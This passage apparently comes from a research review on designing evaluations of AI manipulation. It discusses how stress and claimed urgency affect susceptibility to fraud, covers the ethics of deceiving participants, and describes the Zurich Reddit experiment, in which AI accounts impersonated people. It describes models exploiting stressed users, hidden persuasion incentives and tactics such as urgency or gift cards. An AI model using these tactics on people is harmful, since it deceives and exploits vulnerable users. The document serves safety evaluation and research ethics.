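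These results make it doubtful that stress generally shifts people towards habit. Stress may still have this effect on some people, since some earlier studies found the shift only in those with a strong cortisol response or a limited working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). But Zwosta and colleagues still found no effect when they looked only at stressed people with a clear cortisol response.

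Even if stress strengthens habits, that wouldn't necessarily help a fraudster. A customer who automatically reads out security codes whenever her bank asks could be in more danger, while one who automatically hangs up on unexpected callers could be safer. To test whether stress strengthens habits, an evaluator would have to know participants' habits beforehand and include both requests that fit those habits and requests that don't.

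A related proposal is that stress moves people from careful deliberation to quick intuition. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016) gives this some support. In this meta-analysis, stress impaired working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. The bank customer needs working memory to remember, while reading a message that tells her to move money to a new account, that banks don't ask people to do this. She needs mental flexibility to consider that the sender may not be the bank.

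But poorer working memory does not prove that people have stopped deliberating. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* suggests that stressed people might have preferred the certain win because it required less thought. The certain win was also the safe option, so they might just have been more cautious. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by making the safe choice easy for some participants and difficult for others. If stressed people avoid the difficult choice even when it is the safe one, they are probably saving effort.

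### Stress among fraud victims

Victims often describe scams as stressful. Huang and colleagues interviewed 71 people in Chongqing who had reported telecommunications fraud to the police. Many described threats, such as an accusation that their bank card had been used for money laundering, followed by urgent demands and growing anxiety. The researchers divided these accounts into three stages: the victim comes to trust the fraudster, becomes emotionally involved and then loses control of their behaviour. They caution that the interviews can't establish causation, or even the order of the stages, because people were recalling events whose outcome they already knew.

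Many victims may also have been under stress before the scam began. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey for AARP, an American organisation for older people, in which fraud victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for other respondents. Victims also reported 58% more encounters with fraud, so they may have lost money partly because more fraudsters approached them. The stress of an illness or a divorce lasts much longer than acute stress, and having just lost money may change how people remember a difficult year.

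An experiment that stressed people before showing them a scam would avoid these problems. Kircanski and colleagues came close when they used a rigged game to excite or frustrate people before showing them misleading advertisements, but arousal from a game is not necessarily acute stress. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* describes an experiment that varied time pressure rather than stress. It reports that quantitative research has studied who falls for fraud much more than how frauds work.

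### Stress that the model causes and stress that it exploits

An evaluator may want to know whether a model's messages can cause acute stress, or whether people who are already stressed are easier for a model to manipulate. These questions require different experiments.

To find out whether messages cause stress, the experimenter should randomly assign people to receive either the calm or the frightening theft warning. Participants should rate their stress before the message and again when they make their decision, and a wearable sensor could track their heart rate. Saliva samples taken before the message and about half an hour after it would show whether cortisol had risen.

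Text may not cause as much stress as the Trier test, because nobody is watching the reader. Stress tests that run without human interviewers still need evidence that they work reliably, according to *Study protocol for a systematic review with meta-analysis*, and virtual-reality versions of the Trier test raise cortisol less than the ordinary one. But someone who believes that thieves are taking her savings has more at stake than a volunteer in a mock interview, so a message that causes no stress in an experiment with imaginary money could still cause it in a real fraud.

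A study can also miss an important effect if too few participants respond to the stressor. Suppose that 20% of calm people comply with a harmful request, and that stress raises this to 40% among those whose bodies respond to it. If 75% of the stressed group respond, overall compliance rises by 15 percentage points. If only 26% respond, as in Heyers and colleagues' experiment, it rises by about 5 points, which is much harder to detect. Analysing only the people who responded would not solve the problem, because they may have differed from the others before the experiment.

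To find out whether stressed people are easier to manipulate, the experimenter can stress a random half of the participants with the Trier test and give the other half a control version. Within each half, some people then talk to a manipulative chatbot and others to an honest one that makes the same request. The results might be:

| Share who comply | Honest chatbot | Manipulative chatbot | Added by manipulation |
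|---|---|---|---|
| Unstressed people | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Stressed people, if stress only makes them more compliant | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Stressed people, if stress makes manipulation more effective | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

Without the honest chatbot, an experimenter would see compliance rise in either case and could not tell why.

This experiment may be easier to justify ethically because the stress does not depend on a lie about danger. Meier and colleagues told participants in advance that the job interview was fictitious, and it still raised their cortisol. A theft warning frightens people only if they believe it, so telling them beforehand that it was false would remove most of the fear. Almazrouei, Morgan and Dror (2022), in *A method to induce stress in human subjects in online research environments*, note that experimenters have to cause enough stress to study without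 causing lasting effects. The Trier test makes this easier because researchers know roughly how strong the response will be and how long it will last. The chatbot can also stay calm, and the harmful request can involve a small or imaginary loss.

However, embarrassment in front of a panel may affect decisions differently from fear about the savings at stake. If the stressed group complies more, this shows that a model could exploit existing stress, but not that it could create that stress itself. The participants in these experiments were also mostly healthy people in their twenties, and their response to 15 minutes of stress may be a poor guide to how someone in the middle of a divorce would respond.

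An evaluator could study people with that kind of stress by asking about recent life events before an ordinary persuasion experiment, then randomly assigning everyone to a manipulative or an honest chatbot. If manipulation increased compliance more among people who reported many stressful events, that would suggest stressed users need more protection. It would not prove that stress was the reason, because these people might also be poorer, lonelier or in worse health. But the experimenter would not have to put anyone under additional stress.

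## Separating real time limits from claimed urgency

The fake bank message claims that time is short but sets no real limit. An experimenter could study this kind of pressure by ending the task when a countdown runs out or by having the chatbot say "act now". A countdown leaves people less time to check, whereas a claim of urgency works only if people believe it or react to it. The claim also gives them a clue about the sender, because many people know that fraudsters rush their victims.

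A countdown experiment shows how well people decide when they don't have time to finish checking. A chatbot usually can't impose a real time limit, such as by closing a bank's payment page, but it can claim that time is short. To find out what a model can achieve by talking, an evaluator therefore has to test whether its words get people to skip checks they had time to make. Countdown results don't show this, but they do show how much harm hurrying would do if a claim of urgency made people hurry.

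### When a limit becomes pressure

Researchers often describe time pressure as a comparison between the time a decision requires and the time available. According to *The Impact of Interpersonal Interaction on Purchase Intention in Livestreaming E-Commerce*, pressure may arise when a person has less time to decide than they need. *Development and Evaluation of the Chronic Time Pressure Inventory* defines the feeling in a similar way, as a sense that there is too little time for the necessary tasks. A simple way to express this is as a ratio:

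time pressure = time required / time available

Suppose the bank customer needs eight minutes to read the message, find her bank's real number and call it. If the payment page closes after ten minutes, the ratio of time needed to time available is 0.8 and she can finish. If it closes after four, the ratio is 2 and she has to skip a step. A customer who would never have called the bank might need only one minute, so neither limit would put her under pressure.

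How rushed people feel depends on their own estimates of the time available and the time required. A chatbot that says "you have ten minutes" lowers the customer's estimate of the time available. It could also raise her estimate of the time required, for example by claiming that the bank's phone lines have an hour's wait. An unannounced limit cuts the actual time available, but nobody feels rushed until the page closes.

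*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* follows the psychologists Ordóñez and Benson in distinguishing a time constraint from time pressure. Any deadline is a constraint, but it becomes pressure only if it causes stress and people feel they have to cope with too little time. In the paper's experiment, participants searched the medical literature to answer clinical questions. Earlier research had found that a search took 6.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1 minutes, so the researchers set limits of three, six and nine minutes. They expected these to create pressure on 84%, 50% and 16% of questions, respectively.

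A time limit can also be too long to have any effect. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* reports an experiment in which people matched faces with a target time of one, two or four seconds. They rarely exceeded the two- and four-second targets, but they exceeded the one-second target on one trial in four. Their accuracy was also worst with the one-second target. If the researchers had tested only the two longer limits, they could have wrongly concluded that time pressure doesn't affect face matching.

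### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates a fall in discrimination from a shift in response bias. If "yes" means accepting an offer, the hit rate is the share of good offers that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of bad offers that they accept. Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) are then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

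c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.25 and 20% into −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell good offers from bad, and a higher d′ means they distinguish them better. A positive c means they lean towards saying no, and a negative c towards saying yes.

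Suppose that calm people accept 60% of good offers and 20% of bad ones. Their d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09, and their c is −½ (0.25 − 0.84), or about 0.29. Urgency could change their decisions in several ways:

| | Good offers accepted | Bad offers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Readier to say yes | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Worse at telling offers apart | 48% | 29% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
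| Both | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

In the last row, people's discrimination has worsened and they have also become readier to say yes. If only their discrimination had worsened, they would have turned down more good offers, as in the row above, but they still accept 60% of them.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Suppose a developer adds a general scam warning that makes users more cautious about every offer. If urgency had only made users more willing to accept offers, enough caution would bring them back to accepting 60% of good offers and 20% of bad ones. If urgency had instead made them worse at telling offers apart, enough caution to cut their acceptance of bad offers from 29% to 20% would also cut their acceptance of good ones from 48% to 37%. Some of the good offers they rejected might be genuine fraud alerts from a bank. Users in the second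 case would benefit more from extra time or help with checking, such as a bank that holds large payments for a day.

Anyone comparing studies also has to check what counts as a hit. Some researchers count a hit when a participant accepts something genuine, and others when a participant spots a fake. The choice doesn't affect d′, but it reverses the sign of c, so a c of −0.29 can mean trust in one study and suspicion in another.

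### Experiments with real time limits

The experiment closest to the bank message is in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, by Lyu, Gao and Zhang. They asked 170 people in China to judge whether 16 scenarios were legitimate. Eight scenarios offered a gain and eight threatened a loss, and each set contained four frauds and four genuine cases.

Half of the participants could take as long as they liked. The rest had a time limit on each scenario, which was the average time the first group had taken, rounded up. For the first scenario, that average was 36.4 seconds, so the limit was 40 seconds. If participants ran out of time, the system moved on to the next question.

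The treatment check confirmed that the hurried group felt more time pressure than the unhurried group (scores of 24.29 and 18.25). The hurried group's d′ was lower, at 1.70 compared with 2.49. Time pressure made people worse at spotting frauds that threatened a loss, but had no significant effect on how well they spotted frauds that offered a gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an unexpected gain is itself a strong sign of fraud, which people notice even in a hurry, while a threatened loss takes more careful thought. If they are right, hurrying should be especially dangerous for someone who receives a message about stolen savings.

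A limit slightly above the average time is fairly lenient. A few slow people usually pull an average up, so more than half of the unhurried group could probably have met it. The hurried group may have felt rushed partly because the instructions told them to watch the time and warned that missing answers could affect their payment. The experiment can't separate the effect of the real limit from the effect of these instructions.

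Lyu and colleagues also used only four frauds of each type, so one changed answer moves a participant's hit rate for that type by 25 percentage points. Someone who spots all four has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rate before calculating d′. Lyu and colleagues don't describe an adjustment, and with so few scenarios the choice of adjustment could noticeably affect the results. One unusually convincing scenario could also account for much of the difference between the two types of fraud.

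The methods section says that ratings of 3 and 4 meant "illegal and fake", but the instructions told participants that 4 meant credible. If participants had followed the instructions and the researchers had scored the answers as the methods section describes, people who were good at spotting fraud would have had negative d′ scores. The average scores are well above zero, so the mistake is probably in the paper's description of the scale, not in the scoring.

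The group averages also seem to be on a different scale from the averages for each type of fraud. Average d′ was 0.88 for frauds that threatened a loss and 1.22 for those that offered a gain. These add up to 2.10, the midpoint between the group averages of 1.70 and 2.49, so the researchers appear to have added the scores for the two types together. Averaging them instead would give about 0.85 for the hurried group and 1.25 for the unhurried one, which still leaves a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The published 2.49 is therefore probably not comparable with d′ scores from other experiments.

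Two larger experiments support the main result. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022), Sultan, Tump and colleagues asked 760 Americans whether 32 news headlines were true. Half of the participants saw a six-second countdown and lost a small bonus if they missed it. The researchers chose six seconds because the median response time in a pilot study was 6.9 seconds. In *Email fraud* (2019), Jones, Towse and colleagues asked 224 university students and staff to judge 36 emails, half of which were phishing (fraudulent emails meant to get people to click a link or reveal information). Some participants had five minutes for the whole task, while others worked at their own pace and usually took 10 to 15 minutes.

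| Experiment | What counts as a hit | Time limit | d′ without limit | d′ with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Calling a fraud fraudulent | Unhurried group's average for each scenario, rounded up | 2.49 (apparently a sum) | 1.70 (apparently a sum) |
| Sultan and colleagues | Calling a true headline true | 6 seconds per headline | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Jones and colleagues | Calling a phishing email phishing | 5 minutes for 36 emails | 1.19 | 1.00 |

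Sultan and colleagues also measured response bias. Their results, converted to the formula above, give a c of 0.39 without the time limit and 0.34 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants leaned towards calling headlines false in both conditions. Hurrying made them more likely to believe false headlines and to reject true ones, and their overall accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%. If people respond to offers in the same way, a general warning to be suspicious would not restore the lost accuracy.

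Other research suggests that hurrying mainly makes people believe false things. Sultan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bago and colleagues in which people judged headlines within seven seconds while also doing a second mental task, and could then take their time to revise their answers. The revised answers were more accurate, mostly because people believed fewer false headlines. The second task may have contributed to the early mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

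Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) limited reading time but not decision time in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. For two weeks, 110 people received headlines on their phones as they went about their day. When they had only seven seconds to read a headline, they rated false news as more accurate by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but their ratings of true news did not change significantly. Unlimited time to judge the headlines therefore didn't fully make up for hurried reading. The limit had no detectable effect on whether people intended to share the news, so time pressure may change what people believe without changing what they do.

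A chatbot user can usually reread a message, so a time limit on the whole decision resembles that situation better than a message that disappears. Participants in all of these experiments also judged other people's offers or news stories, with at most a small reward at stake. Someone who thinks she is losing her savings might check more carefully, or might be too frightened to check at all.

### How people respond to claims of urgency

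A claim of urgency can make a message seem important or make it look like a scam. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 working Americans, using details of their jobs. Participants rated how convincing each email was and explained what made the best and worst ones convincing or not. They made 82 comments about urgency that were clearly favourable or unfavourable. In 43 of these (52.4%), they said it made an email more convincing, and in 39 (47.6%), less convincing. One participant said that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another became suspicious on noticing any pressure.

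With so few comments, the small majority could easily be due to chance. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, which gave them a reason to treat pressure as a warning sign. The researchers did not decide which emails would be urgent, and people don't always know what influenced them. But the comments suggest that urgency, like fear, could persuade some people and put off others, leaving overall compliance unchanged.

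By comparison, 72 of the 95 comments about rewards and favours were positive. A model that learned which tactics people find convincing might therefore offer a gift card instead of setting a deadline, and an evaluator who looked only for urgency would miss it.

Field experiments partly avoid the problem of forewarning. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and record who clicks. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018) covers nine such emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. The researchers had the emails rated for their use of authority and urgency, and report that both affected how susceptible employees were.

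Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, found no such effect of urgency. Over a year, more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies received more than 13,000 emails based on 31 templates. Urgent emails were no more or less likely than others to lead to unsafe actions (p > 0.7), and fear correlated only very weakly with unsafe actions (0.02). Any employee who did something unsafe had to complete a training course. Tóth and colleagues suggest that people had become familiar with urgent messages and learned to distrust them.

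Neither result isolates the effect of urgency, because the emails differed in many other ways. For example, 10.6% of recipients fell for an email asking for quick approval and 2.6% fell for one about unread Teams messages, though Tóth and colleagues classed both as urgent. Having thousands of recipients makes each rate more precise, but the comparison between urgent and non-urgent emails still includes only nine emails in one study and 31 in the other. To isolate urgency, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the same email with or without a deadline.

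In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied repeated clicking among 19,341 employees of a US university who received emails from 17 phishing campaigns. They estimate that clicking on one email, and then seeing a training page, raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the first email was urgent. It was also stronger when the two emails used similar tactics. In the main model, it rose from about 4 points when the emails shared no tactics to about 11 when they used exactly the same ones. This suggests that people who fall for an urgent email may be slow to learn from it, but it doesn't show that urgent emails get more clicks.

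Reviews of the wider literature also report mixed results. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* cites evidence that people focus on urgent cues and overlook the sender, grammar and spelling, but it also mentions studies in which demanding a quick decision did not change how people processed an email. Khadka, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy*, report that scarcity, which includes short deadlines, was among the least effective tactics in some studies. In the experiment described in *Creative Persuasion*, deadlines did not predict whether phishing emails succeeded, but an authoritative tone did.

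Phishing exercises are also limited because they record how people respond to fake emails but not to genuine ones, which gives evaluators a false alarm rate but no hit rate. If urgency raises clicks from 10% to 15%, employees may have become worse at recognising phishing, or they may just be opening more of their email. To calculate d′ or c, researchers would need to know how often the same people respond to genuine urgent emails.

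### Testing limits and claims together

An experimenter can separate the two treatments by crossing them, so that some participants get a countdown, some get a claim of urgency from the chatbot, some get both and some get neither. The countdown should appear on the page in neutral wording, and only the chatbot should say that time is short. Otherwise the time limit also includes a warning, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

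Crossing the treatments also shows whether they strengthen each other. A countdown might make the chatbot's claim more believable, or it might hurry people so much that the claim has no further effect. The claim will be true only for participants who have a countdown, and those who see no clock may doubt it. The experimenter should ask everyone how rushed they felt and how much time they thought they had.

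Participants need to see several good and several bad offers, with countdowns and claims of urgency equally common on both. If only the bad offers are urgent, participants can learn to reject anything urgent, and the experimenter will mistake this for good judgement. Hydari and colleagues' results suggest that one mistake can affect the next decision, so the offers should appear in a random order and participants should not learn which ones were bad until the end.

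A pilot study without a time limit shows how long people need. It should use separate participants, so that the experimenter can set the limits first and then assign everyone in the main study at random. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the unhurried group must have answered first, because the limits depended on their times. Choosing limits by the share of pilot participants who would have met them is safer than using the average time, which a few slow people can raise. Testing two limits, such as one that half the pilot group would have met and one that only a quarter would have, reduces the risk that neither creates pressure.

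A single limit will still be harder on slow readers. Basing each person's limit on how quickly they finished a practice conversation would reduce that problem. A total time for the whole task is simpler, and *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* notes that some researchers use one. But it lets people save time on easy offers and spend it on hard ones, so the experimenter can't be sure which decisions they made under pressure.

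Some participants will run out of time, and leaving them out can distort the results. Suppose 24 of 100 unhurried people accept a bad offer. With a countdown, 24 of 100 again accept it, 56 refuse and 20 are still checking when time runs out. If the experimenter drops those 20, acceptance appears to have risen from 24% to 30%. But in a fraud, a person who is still checking has kept their money. The experimenter should report unfinished decisions separately and include everyone when calculating the share who accepted.

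Recording response times helps explain how a claim of urgency works. If people who read "act now" decide faster, check less and have a lower d′, the claim has probably hurried them into mistakes. If they take just as long but comply more, it may have made the threat seem more serious. Sultan and colleagues recommend drift-diffusion models, which use choices and response times together. These models treat a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends at a threshold for yes or no. They can help show whether people decided on less evidence or leaned towards one answer from the start, although they suit quick judgements better than long conversations.

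The experimenter could also let people revise their decisions without a time limit, as Bago and colleagues did. If many withdraw from bad offers but keep good ones, the extra time has helped them tell the two apart. If they withdraw from both equally, they have mostly become more cautious. To test a remedy, the experimenter could make a randomly chosen group wait before their first decision takes effect, as a bank might hold a payment.

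## Setting limits on frightening or rushing participants

An experimenter has to frighten or rush people to measure the effect of pressure. The rules can allow mild pressure if participants know it may come, but they rarely allow experiments that work only because people believe they or their families are in real danger.

### The rules

Most US rules on research with people go back to the 1979 Belmont Report, in which a national commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and giving extra protection to those less able to decide. Beneficence means keeping harm as low and benefits as high as possible. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers don't run unpleasant studies on whoever is cheapest to recruit.

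Under federal regulations, a study counts as minimal risk only if both the probability and the size of the expected harm are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. A study that mildly worries 60 out of 100 participants may qualify, but one that gives a single participant a panic attack probably doesn't. A review board can approve a riskier study if the likely benefits justify the risks, but it can't waive informed consent for it.

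The regulations exempt "benign behavioral interventions" from most requirements. According to Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, these must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. Researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Examples include playing an online game and deciding how to share a small amount of cash with someone else.

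Researchers who deceive participants about the nature or purpose of a study lose the exemption, unless the participants agreed beforehand that they might be unaware of or misled about it. The Social Security Administration's regulations use the same wording because many federal agencies share one rule. In an example from UC Santa Barbara, researchers randomly assign customers to one of two common tipping policies. The customers agree to take part knowing that the study involves deception, but they learn the details only at the end.

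According to SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), the exemption exists because a board's review would add little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance. SACHRP is the committee that advises the US health department on protecting research participants. Its reasoning doesn't extend to a frightening lie. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) excludes deception about anything that may substantially upset or distress people. This is only one university's reading of the exemption, but a message that frightens people badly could hardly count as harmless under any reading.

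The American Psychological Association's ethics code is stricter, and bars psychologists from deceiving prospective participants about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. In other studies, psychologists may use deception only if they show that the study has significant value and that no honest method is feasible. They must then explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data.

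The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) covers medical research, so it applies to a study of chatbots and savings only by analogy. It is still relevant because its central principle is that the search for knowledge never takes precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. It also requires treatment and compensation for people harmed by research.

None of these rules covers every evaluator. The federal regulations apply mainly to research that US agencies conduct or fund, so a company that tests its own model with its own money may have no legal duty to consult a review board.

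### Three cases

Suppose an evaluator gives participants ten seconds to decide whether to stake a $1 bonus on a chatbot's advice. The time limit is real and the instructions mention it. This resembles the exempt examples because it is a short game for a small sum and involves no deception. The most likely harm is unfairness to people who read slowly or use a screen reader. Letting everyone who runs out of time keep the dollar removes most of that harm. If the chatbot falsely claims that an offer is about to end, that is deception, and participants have to agree beforehand that they may be misled.

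A second evaluator plans to tell participants, falsely, that someone is taking money from their own bank accounts. A general agreement to be misled wouldn't be enough, because a participant who signed up for a study of "online decisions" did not agree to spend twenty minutes believing her rent money was gone. She might freeze her card or borrow from a friend before anyone told her the truth. The study isn't exempt from review, and the board would have to consider the most vulnerable participants, such as someone who recently lost their savings to fraud. If the evaluator can reasonably expect the study to severely distress such people, the psychologists' code prohibits it.

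A board could more easily approve a version in which the account exists only within the study and holds a $3 bonus, but that version would frighten people less.

In the third case, participants get a phone call in which a cloned voice of a relative begs for money after an accident. This would cause severe distress, and participants might call the police or drive across town in a panic. The relative may also never have agreed to the use of their voice. Participants could give meaningful consent only if they were told that the call was fake, so no version of the test should be approved if it relies on them believing the call.

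### What happens to participants

Research on painful subjects usually does less harm than one might expect. A 2015 meta-analysis by Anna Jaffe and colleagues found that trauma research causes some immediate distress, but it is generally not extreme. Participants, including those with post-traumatic stress disorder, mostly did not regret taking part. A 2012 experiment by Elizabeth Yeater and colleagues directly tested the comparison in the definition of minimal risk. About 500 students either answered questions about trauma and sex or took tests of mental ability. Both groups rated ordinary stresses of life as more distressing than the study.

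Most people also seem to recover quickly from laboratory stress tests. In Heyers and colleagues' experiment, stress ratings had fallen most of the way back to baseline half an hour after the Trier test.

These findings are reassuring about unpleasant research in general, but they don't cover the fake bank message. Someone who answers questions about an assault knows that the event is in the past, and someone who gives a speech to a stern panel knows that the panel is part of a study. A participant who believes a theft warning thinks the threat is real and current. People who expected the trauma studies to upset them could also decline to take part, so the volunteers may have been hardier than people who get an unexpected scare.

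Small studies can also miss rare reactions. If 1% of people react severely, there is still about a 5% chance that none of 300 participants will (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An evaluator who took that result as proof of safety and then tested 5,000 people might harm about 50 of them.

Researchers rely on debriefing, the explanation participants get at the end, to remove both false beliefs and distress. The evidence that it corrects false beliefs is fairly good. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models raised belief substantially, and later corrections reversed the increase. However, participants whose model promoted a theory reported more trust in AI than those whose model debunked it. An evaluator who corrects only the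 false claim may therefore leave participants too trusting of the chatbot that misled them.

False beliefs about oneself may be harder to remove. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores were made up. People still judged their own ability by those scores, but much less so when the researchers also explained how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. Someone who hands money to a fake bank in a study may likewise leave convinced that she is gullible, even after learning that the bank was fake.

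There is less reason to be confident that debriefing undoes the effects of fear. Learning that there was no theft removes the reason to be afraid, but it may leave a person angry or humiliated. Averages can also hide people for whom debriefing failed. If 10 people in a group of 100 still hold a false belief 18 points more strongly than at the start, and the other 90 hold it 2 points less strongly, the group's average is back at its starting level.

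Debriefing also can't help participants who leave before it happens. The most frightened may be the most likely to close the window and ring their bank, so the people who most need the explanation may not see it.

### How Google DeepMind protected its participants

Akbulut and colleagues avoided most of these dangers by keeping the stakes small and largely fictitious. The donations and investments that participants thought they were making never took place. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report to argue that inducing real harm is indefensible, and they treat small apparent losses as indicators of larger risks. An internal Google DeepMind committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the experiments.

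At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it. Any experiment that depends on deception could usefully copy the quiz, because people can click past a page of text without reading it. But someone can understand the explanation, answer every question correctly and still be upset. This probably mattered little here, since participants mostly enjoyed the conversations. For the same reason, the experiments didn't test how well these arrangements would work for frightened people.

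An internal committee also works for a company that has an interest in the results. Independent chairs reduce that conflict but don't remove it, and an outside board would be better placed to refuse a study the company badly wanted. The committee's independence will matter more if the stakes rise, and King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

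Other studies have hidden one feature from participants while being open about the unpleasant side. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) warned participants about contentious content and let them stop at any time, but told them only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treated its study as "authorized deception". Participants consented to the procedures without knowing that the AI had a hidden incentive. They learned about it at the end, when they also received contact details for the researchers and the review board.

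### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment linked to the University of Zurich was not open in this way. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that they used semi-automated AI accounts to comment on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For some posts, a model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier contributions and inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

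The researchers didn't tell the forum's members that they were in an experiment, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment to ensure it wasn't harmful. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they falsely told the model that users had given informed consent.

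A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university told Research Live that this advice was not legally binding (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September and started the experiment only afterwards. In their summary, the researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

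The moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025. They said the faculty's ethics commission had formally warned the principal investigator, but had judged the risks, including trauma, to be minimal and declined to block publication. After an outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit removed the accounts and said it would send formal legal demands to the university and the researchers.

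The commission may have been right about trauma, since the comments were arguments on subjects such as dangerous dogs and housing costs. But the researchers wronged members even if they caused no distress. Members had asked to hear from other people and got invented testimony, and the researchers had enrolled them without asking. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, argued that the experiment also harmed the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were debating people.

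Asking each person for consent would not fully protect a community like this one, because comments also affect people who only read them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI comments, suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting communities, disclosing AI authorship and banning impersonation. The University of Zurich committee has said it will adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before similar experiments.

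The researchers had a scientific reason for secrecy, since paid participants know they are being observed. But their design had a serious flaw because they discarded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 of the original 1,061. If the type of comment affected whether users deleted their posts, the comparison between types is biased. A study's expected value helps justify its risks, so a board should consider flaws like this before approving any deception.

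Researchers can also study hidden persuasion in a setting they control. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to use a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Hiding the persuasion still raises a question of consent, but a researcher who provides the chatbot knows who used it and can debrief them, which is impossible with the unknown readers of a public forum.

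### Whether the prevalence of scams justifies mild ones in research

People who would allow more frightening experiments can argue that these meet the definition of minimal risk, because fake messages from banks are part of daily life and a milder one in a study exposes people to nothing new. Employers' phishing exercises expose staff to similar messages. Fraudsters will learn how models frighten people even if researchers don't test it, and their victims will get neither a debriefing nor their money back. Many people would consider it worthwhile for 1,000 participants to each have ten unpleasant minutes if the results helped a developer prevent 20 people from losing their savings.

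Opponents can reply that the same argument would allow a researcher to stage a burglary in a participant's home, since burglary is part of daily life in many cities, yet no board would approve that. They read the definition as referring to risks that people accept as ordinary, which excludes the harm that criminals do. The calculation also leaves out consent. The 20 people who keep their savings are not the 1,000 who were frightened. Burdening one person for another's benefit is normally justified by the first person's agreement, and participants haven't agreed to a burden that the researcher conceals from them.

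The title of *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) recalls the medical trials in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine, a precedent for exposing people to something harmful for the public's benefit. But a volunteer who knows about a virus can still catch it, whereas someone who knows a bank warning is fake is unlikely to be afraid of it. Staff can also watch an infected volunteer around the clock and treat them if necessary.

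Most persuasion experiments recruit online workers, so the experimenter can't see whether a participant is crying or check an answer to a screening question. Workers who need the money may hide a history of panic attacks to get into the study, and may not dare to leave once it upsets them. This is also a problem of justice, because people on low incomes would bear the distress of research that protects everyone. Bringing participants into a laboratory would help, but it costs more and usually means a smaller and less varied sample.

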